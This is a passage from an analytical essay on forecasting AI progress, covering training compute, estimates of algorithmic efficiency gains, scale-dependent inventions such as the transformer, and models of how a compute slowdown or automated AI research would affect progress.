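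Post-training is the stage after pre-training, where a model can practice on problems and learn from its successes. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training so much more productive that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the newer post-training gives about the same result as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older kind. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

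OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments and more high-quality training problems, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had no time for this because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats OpenAI's decision not to use a model that large as some evidence that it expected little from further pre-training compared with reinforcement learning. The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for future training compute. If time was the problem, training compute should start growing again once developers have worked out how to scale post-training.

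Scaling did bring the expected improvement in GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 language models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. The models varied widely in size but used similar methods, so they show what more pre-training compute achieves when algorithms barely change. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute and performed at least as well as the Llama trend predicted. But by then OpenAI had a much cheaper way to get that improvement.

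OpenAI's total compute use can grow even when its final training runs shrink. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A forecaster who counts only the final run therefore measures a small and changing share of the total.

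In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but there seems to be no public estimate of training compute for them or for the other leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders can still follow spending, chip sales and test scores, but they can't check how training compute relates to capability in the newest systems.

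Compute is arguably the largest single input to AI progress, though not by much. By Alexander's figures, physical compute accounted for about 54% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and algorithms accounted for the rest. Using the fivefold growth on Epoch AI's dashboard instead, compute's share is 59%. Training compute is less reliable as a measure of progress. Extrapolating by training compute from similarly built models predicted GPT-4.5's performance well, but ranking OpenAI's 2025 models by training compute alone would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

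## How fast do algorithms improve, and do the gains come steadily or in jumps?

The corrected forecasts that point to about 2030 assume that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. That rate comes from a 2024 study of language models. Some later estimates are as high as twenty times a year, and some researchers doubt that there is a steady rate. If the gains depend on occasional big inventions, a forecaster can't predict when they will come by extending a trend. Efficiency might also be rising mainly because developers keep using more compute, in which case its growth would slow whenever growth in compute did.

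### Two ways to measure it

The most direct method is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute the most efficient model needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet's accuracy at labeling photographs. These are the networks that set a new record for efficiency:

| Network | Year | Reduction in compute compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3-fold |
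| MobileNet | 2017 | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44-fold |

This is the doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year, that Cotra took as her starting point. But the total depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping it there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. They also gave every network except AlexNet a smoother learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of each training adjustment), and this often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

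The choice of task matters even more. In translation, a 2017 system matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, so efficiency doubled about every six months.

Epoch AI calls this method "lines on a graph" in its 2026 essay on software progress. It works poorly for recent language models because few of them have similar abilities and known training compute, so its estimates are noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to a 240-million-fold gain in a year. Taking the median over many such lines helps reduce the noise. According to Epoch AI, Aaron Scher got a median of 16-fold a year this way in 2025, and his overall guess was 20-fold.

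The other method fits a statistical model to performance, compute and time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, with their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law like the one in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, with N parameters and an amount D of training data. They then assumed that each parameter and each piece of data becomes more useful every year:

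effective parameters = N × e^(g × years)

effective data = D × e^(h × years)

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of g and h. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, so efficiency grows about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their model, and the ten best together gave a similar estimate of 7.8 months, with a wider interval.

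Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. Their model of the score is simpler:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, with each generation trained using a single recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

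The estimate of k is very uncertain because each generation has only four models. The original Llama models alone imply a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because its score rose less with extra compute, so algorithms must account for more of the overall improvement. The researchers were suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

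### A range from twofold to fiftyfold

Epoch AI lists these estimates along with one of threefold a year from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). Epoch AI's own best guess is tenfold a year, after counting the compute used in post-training.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | none given |
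| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, with updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold median, 20-fold overall guess | 2 to 200 (80%, for the overall guess) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The language-model estimates all suggest fast progress, but they are not independent. They draw on a limited pool of models with known training compute, and the essay's author also worked on the 2024 study. The estimates could be too low, because none fully captures improvements in post-training, or too high, because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at other work.

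Forecast dates vary widely across this range. The table below uses the earlier example of a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in 2020, with physical compute growing fivefold a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12.0 | 2032 |
| 3-fold | 10.2 | 2030 |
| 10-fold | 7.1 | 2027 |
| 50-fold | 5.0 | 2025 |

If algorithms had improved fiftyfold a year since 2020, developers would have crossed a threshold of 10^35 FLOP in 2025. That date has already passed, so the threshold would have been too low. Under Epoch AI's best guess, developers would cross it next year.

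### Separating algorithms from compute

It's hard to tell how much of an improvement came from algorithms because newer models usually have both better algorithms and more compute. Ho and colleagues named this as a limitation of their 2024 estimate.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes another source of error. The 2024 model assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year, but some are ahead of others, and developers probably choose how much compute to use after testing their algorithms at small scale. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the model attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if better algorithms let developers compete with less data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of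 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in one case and 93% in another.

Whitfill found a hint that the 2024 estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, the exponent that determines how quickly errors fall with more data is about 0.37, while the 2024 model puts it at about 0.04. If extra data helps that much more, less of the improvement comes from algorithms. Whitfill's rough calculation suggests that the 2024 model overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13% a year. But he calculated this only for the efficiency of data use, and warned that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

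Epoch AI calls Whitfill's objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", but still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely because different methods give similar estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to build. The 2025 estimate from Llama models avoids part of the problem by measuring the effect of compute within a single training recipe. Among other solutions, Whitfill suggests experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets.

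### Taking a transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study implies. They measured each invention's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. They revised their results in 2026.

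Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which each word in a passage can draw directly on the others. Before then, researchers mostly used recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Since 2017, researchers have replaced many of the transformer's smaller parts. Gundlach and colleagues changed one part at a time in a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

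| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

These gains are small, and multiplying them overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues returned four parts of the transformer to older versions, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the individual gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, against a predicted 21.7-fold. Changing one part at a time can exaggerate that part's importance because an older part fits poorly with the rest. They compare this to putting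 a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T.

They took other gains from published studies, including twofold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. All the gains together come to about 76-fold at small scale, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

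### An advantage that grows with scale

Their proposed explanation is that some inventions are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Sorting shows how an algorithm's advantage can grow with scale even if nobody improves the algorithm. A simple method takes roughly n² steps to sort n names, while a faster one called quicksort takes about n × log₂ n. Quicksort therefore needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand names and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

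To test whether the transformer works the same way, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. They subtracted the error that no model can avoid and fitted a power law to what was left:

remaining error = A ÷ C^a

A larger exponent a means that error falls faster as training compute C increases. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. On these fits, every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its efficiency advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Transformers with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the increase in the exponent came from the architecture rather than later refinements.

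Another scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for choosing a model's size. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that training data should grow as fast as model size, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain without running an experiment. They assumed the Chinchilla formula is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 rule. At large scale, the waste grows with compute.

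Putting the pieces together and extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they assign to 2023, gives this reconstruction:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes together | about 3,360 | 100% |

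The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. In this reconstruction, efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023.

The total is still smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it is supposed to explain, by a factor of 6.5 according to Gundlach and colleagues. They think the gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in their exponents. But they treat the 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. If the compute requirement had halved every eight months for all 11 years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be a factor of 28.

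### From 29 million parameters to 2023

All the experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. Training an LSTM of that size on 40 tokens per parameter takes roughly 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figures therefore extend the LSTM trend by about five orders of magnitude.

A small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimated gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the conclusion that a few changes dominate is more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate. Their estimate in an earlier version of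 the paper, which Epoch AI discusses in its essay, was more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP.

The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They did test two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse than one-layer LSTMs. However, they trained both kinds of model on passages of only 128 tokens, which may have made the transformer look worse than it is. Ho and colleagues note that transformers may have a larger advantage on long passages.

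The compute they assign to 2023 is also low for a leading model, because it follows the trend for notable models in general. It is only about a twenty-fourth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. If the fitted slopes hold at larger scales, the largest developers gained much more than 352-fold from the transformer. Epoch AI points out that the scale dependence might change with scale, and only larger experiments can settle whether it does.

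### The choice of baseline

Scale dependence makes it harder to say how fast algorithms are improving. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because a transformer's advantage over an LSTM increases with compute. But their gain over ordinary "dense" transformers, which use the whole network for every word, stays at twofold.

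After three years, a researcher comparing against the LSTM baseline would report that algorithms had become more than four times as efficient, even though nobody had invented anything in that time. A developer already using transformers would have gained only the benefit of the extra compute.

A compute forecast therefore needs to measure its threshold and its rate of progress from the same baseline. Cotra stated her thresholds in terms of 2020 algorithms, which already included the transformer. Excluding the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the gain in the reconstruction is about 9.5-fold from 2017 to 2023, or 1.5-fold a year. That is only slightly faster than the rates Cotra assumed, and half the threefold rate that critics have used to correct her. But the reconstruction leaves out improvements in data and post-training, so it doesn't show that she was right.

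### How much was the transformer worth?

Estimates of the transformer's contribution range from sevenfold to several hundredfold. Ho and colleagues estimated it at 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a log scale, that is about 20% of the total gain in their data, compared with 72% in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

Gundlach and colleagues credit the 2024 study with a 60-fold estimate, but that figure seems to come from Hernandez and Brown. The 2024 study quotes their 61-fold gain in translation as an example. Hernandez and Brown compared the transformer with a system from three years earlier, so the 61-fold gain includes other improvements made in between. They found only a ninefold gain over GNMT, a stronger system from about a year before the transformer, which is close to the 2024 study's own estimate.

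Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for training 20- to 50-fold, based on translation results in the original transformer paper. The lower figure compares a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP with an earlier system that used 7.7 × 10^19. The upper figure compares a larger transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, with a system that used 1.2 × 10^21. Both earlier systems were ensembles, which combine several models. Ensembles use a lot of compute for a small improvement, so these comparisons probably make the transformer's savings look larger than they were.

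Scale explains some of the remaining difference. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels, and their 352-fold figure applies to 2023 levels. In the 2024 statistical model, the transformer lowers the error by a fixed proportion at every scale, so its estimated gain rises only from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10^25. A strong scale effect would not have shown up in that model even if it existed.

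Sanderson and colleagues also tested whether other inventions depend on scale. They added inventions to a small baseline language model and trained versions with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Invention | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
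| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A value below one means the invention made training less efficient. Sanderson and colleagues had predicted that the gains from multi-query and sparse attention would depend on scale, and both did better in the larger model, but only about matched the baseline. They had classed the other inventions as independent of scale, but their combined gain fell by almost half in the larger model. Some inventions may therefore matter less as models grow, which would offset part of the growing advantage of others. Two similar model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run lasted only 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what full training of the larger model would take.

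The two groups also disagree about the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which Sanderson and colleagues estimate at 7- to 11-fold, while Gundlach and colleagues allow at most twofold. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which were made by different companies and differ in many other ways. If the gain is sevenfold, the reconstructed total rises from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the share due to the two scale-dependent changes falls from 88% to 77%.

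### Better data

Efficiency has also improved among transformers, which the switch to transformers can't explain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. A tenfold yearly rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, a transformer released almost six years earlier. The designs of the two models don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large.

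Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the difference, and credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for this view. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter the text heavily, add synthetic examples aimed at the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data. The 2024 study can't separate better data from algorithms that make better use of the same data, so its threefold rate includes both.

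Some of the gain from data may be an accounting error. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities while using about 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, so distillation looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But it can't produce the first model with a new ability, because someone has to train the larger model first. Such gains are therefore weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Some of the studies excluded distilled models where they could and still found fast progress, so distillation explains at most part of the gain.

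Developers can continuously filter text or write better examples, which would make progress steadier than the history of architectures suggests. But nobody seems to have measured how gains from data change with scale, the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace examined areas such as chess, Go, physics simulations and optimization. Hernandez and Brown quote her conclusion that improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware did. She considered these figures optimistic, partly because problems with good measures of progress may be the ones where progress is fastest.

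Software that solves mixed-integer programs, a type of optimization problem, has one of the steadiest records of improvement. On the same hardware, its speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. But that speed is measured by the total time taken to solve 1,892 different problems, and Hernandez and Brown say that the averaging explains part of the smoothness. An idea that suddenly made one kind of problem easy would barely affect the total. Scores that combine many AI benchmarks can hide jumps in the same way.

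The 2024 study of language models can't show whether progress was smooth, because its formula assumes a constant rate. Ho and colleagues checked whether the rate had changed by splitting their data at each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, but the other four splits showed little difference. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speedup, and said they could easily miss a smaller one with their data.

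A jump can be measured in years of normal progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the 7.2-fold estimate for the transformer equals 1.8 years of progress, and the 77-fold estimate equals four. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have fallen two to four years behind once developers switched. That error is serious in a forecast of the next five years but small compared with the uncertainty in the threshold.

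Another change may have come in April 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast on their capability score after that month, just short of the twofold speedup they had set as their standard. The result is only suggestive, because their method also found a speedup in an average of 38% of simulations that had none. Reasoning models seem the likely cause, since every model that raised the top score after October 2024 was one, but the estimated speedup began several months before OpenAI released the first of them.

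All these records may omit the largest jumps, because each begins only after some system has the ability it tracks. Hernandez and Brown guess that DQN, an earlier DeepMind system for video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Nobody would have paid for that experiment, so no efficiency chart includes the jump.

### Two readings of the same experiments

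One conclusion Gundlach and colleagues draw from their results is that progress came from very few inventions. They describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes in architecture, and suggest that future progress may also depend on finding new architectures. If so, algorithmic progress comes in jumps, and a smooth trend in efficiency is a poor guide to when the next jump will happen.

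They also conclude that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress. In their reconstruction, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew at least fourfold between 2017 and 2023, simply because developers trained larger models. Compute grew at a fairly regular rate, so measured efficiency did too. On this reading, the steady trend is real but would weaken if compute stopped growing.

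Both conclusions fit the data because the gain required both the inventions and the compute. At 10^16 FLOP, all the innovations up to 2023 might have brought only a 20-fold gain. A developer who increased compute a millionfold but kept using LSTMs would have gained nothing from the transformer. There is no single correct way to divide a 352-fold gain between the people who invented the transformer in 2017 and those who later paid to train larger ones.

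The readings predict different things when training compute grows slowly. If larger models produced most of the gain, efficiency should also have improved slowly over the past couple of years. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier cause. This counts against scale as the only explanation, but it doesn't show how long such gains can continue.

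Forecasters who use compute alone with a fixed threefold rate avoid choosing between these readings by assuming that the future will resemble the average of the past. If they expect spending to slow but keep the threefold rate, they also assume that algorithms will improve just as quickly without the extra compute.

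## Does more compute bring better algorithms with it?

Forecasters who rely on compute alone can reply that more compute leads to better algorithms. Researchers test ideas by training models with them, so finding better algorithms takes compute. If this link is reliable, forecasters don't have to predict algorithmic progress separately.

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues built a model around this idea to predict how METR's time horizon would grow if AI companies could no longer expand their compute at the recent pace.

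### From compute growth to time horizons

The model starts from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of task that leading AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for research and development (R&D), which covers training runs and experiments, also grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate.

Whitfill and colleagues connect the trends with two equations. The first makes the time horizon a function of effective compute:

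Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. They don't assume any particular shape for F. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt = constant × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

This is equivalent to the growth equation in Davidson's model, except that the only research input is E, the compute that researchers use for experiments. Again, λ sets the return to extra input and β reflects how much harder ideas get to find. The main result follows in four steps:

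1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles where the extra experiments just make up for the harder ideas. Algorithms then grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute.
2. The time horizon grows at ε × (growth of C + growth of A), where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.
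3. If companies divide their R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. The horizon then grows at ε × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of R&D compute.
4. The horizon and R&D compute have both grown at constant rates, so ε must have been constant too.

The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. These values imply that the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute, which is close to the observed ratio.

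The next table shows what this means for a compute-only forecast if a developer is six orders of magnitude short of a threshold, compute and algorithms both improve threefold a year at first, and λ/β is 1.

| Growth in compute | Years if algorithms keep improving threefold | Years if algorithms slow down with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Half that rate (1.7-fold a year) | 8.4 | 12.6 |

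A fixed rate of algorithmic progress does no harm while compute keeps growing steadily. In a slowdown, it hides two thirds of the delay.

### Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, the time horizon for any fixed set of algorithms should rise with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the slope should be the same for every set. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes built using nearly the same methods. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

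Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The points leveled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the larger models had less data for their size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same prediction error, which raised the R² to 0.949.

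The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families. Both are transformers, so the test can't show whether a bigger design change would alter the slope, as the change from LSTMs to transformers did in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it covers only the first equation. Whitfill and colleagues assume the second, in which only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. They call this assumption plausible and say it keeps the model simple.

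### Forecasts for a slowdown

The time-horizon forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported, and assumes that FLOP per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute stays close to its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. After 2030, the forecast assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate.

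| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, for example, a milestone due one year later would slip by one year, and one due five years later would slip by five.

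The forecasts are sensitive to the shape of F. When Whitfill and colleagues used a curve instead of a straight line, the fit to the Llama and Qwen data improved to 0.972, and extra compute brought smaller gains at larger scales. With the curve, the forecast delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

Newer measurements are also hard to reconcile with the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in METR's updated tests the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. If the horizon follows compute, growth in R&D compute must also have sped up by at least half. Growth in AI chip sales slowed after 2023, though leading companies could have moved more of their chips into research. New methods for training reasoning models may explain the speedup better, but it would then come from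 an idea that the model doesn't treat separately.

### What past inventions cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

Some important ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which a single H100 running at full speed could perform in about eleven hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, many of them because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But such methods can still require many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads training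 across many chips, used nearly 600 times the hardware capacity that the transformer paper did.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have blocked only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If he is right, progress doesn't depend on experimental compute as strictly as the second equation implies.

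His figures understate how much compute researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that tests an idea at larger scale. But researchers might have managed with less if they had needed to. He also counts every innovation equally, although blocking the transformer would have mattered far more than blocking a slightly better way of normalizing signals. A cap can also remove most of an invention's benefit without preventing the invention. Researchers could have invented the transformer under either cap, but according to Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage grew with training compute.

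Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. That is faster than chips got cheaper, so researchers were spending more on experiments. The largest training runs have grown faster still, more than fourfold a year since 2010, so published experiments have become smaller relative to the models they are meant to improve. This suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, unless companies do the expensive checking privately.

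### Researchers or compute?

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation. Based on estimates for OpenAI, they give labor about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third. They say OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. With this change, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The drop is still large because compute also trains the models directly and because this calculation assumes slow staff growth. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year. If R&D compute grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, the formula gives a reduction of 37% with that staff growth and 42% with the slower growth assumed here. Both figures assume that companies keep hiring at the same pace when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same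 investment pays for staff and compute, so hiring might slow as well.

The same money pays for research staff and experimental compute, so it is hard to tell from past data which one mattered. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that both grow roughly threefold a year. If the two have always grown together, a model in which researchers drive progress fits the past data about as well as one in which compute does.

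Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used prices to try to estimate how easily labor and compute can replace each other in AI research. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labor with compute should buy much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this response. If it is above 1, extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, progress eventually stalls without more compute, however much labor there is. At zero, extra labor achieves nothing unless compute grows with it.

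The study used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in total, each covering one company in one year. When research compute was measured in FLOP, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, which implies that labor could easily replace compute. When compute was measured by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

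The answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell while leading models grew. Companies bought far more FLOP per employee as FLOP got cheaper, which looks like substituting compute for labor. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive, even compared with wages, and companies kept paying for them as if they were essential.

Neither estimate is conclusive, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute and assumed it was always one third of training compute. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

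### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems can do research, a company with more chips can run more of them, whereas extra chips don't help it train human researchers any faster. Compute then provides research labor as well as experiments, which strengthens the link between compute and algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. Some of this shift has already begun. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

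Automated research could also weaken the link. In Davidson's model, AI systems that do research improve the software they run on. If that feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas, AI progress speeds up even without new chips. A forecaster tracking only compute would miss the speedup, because compute would not be growing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that no such process is under way, and say their model holds only until one begins.

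Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

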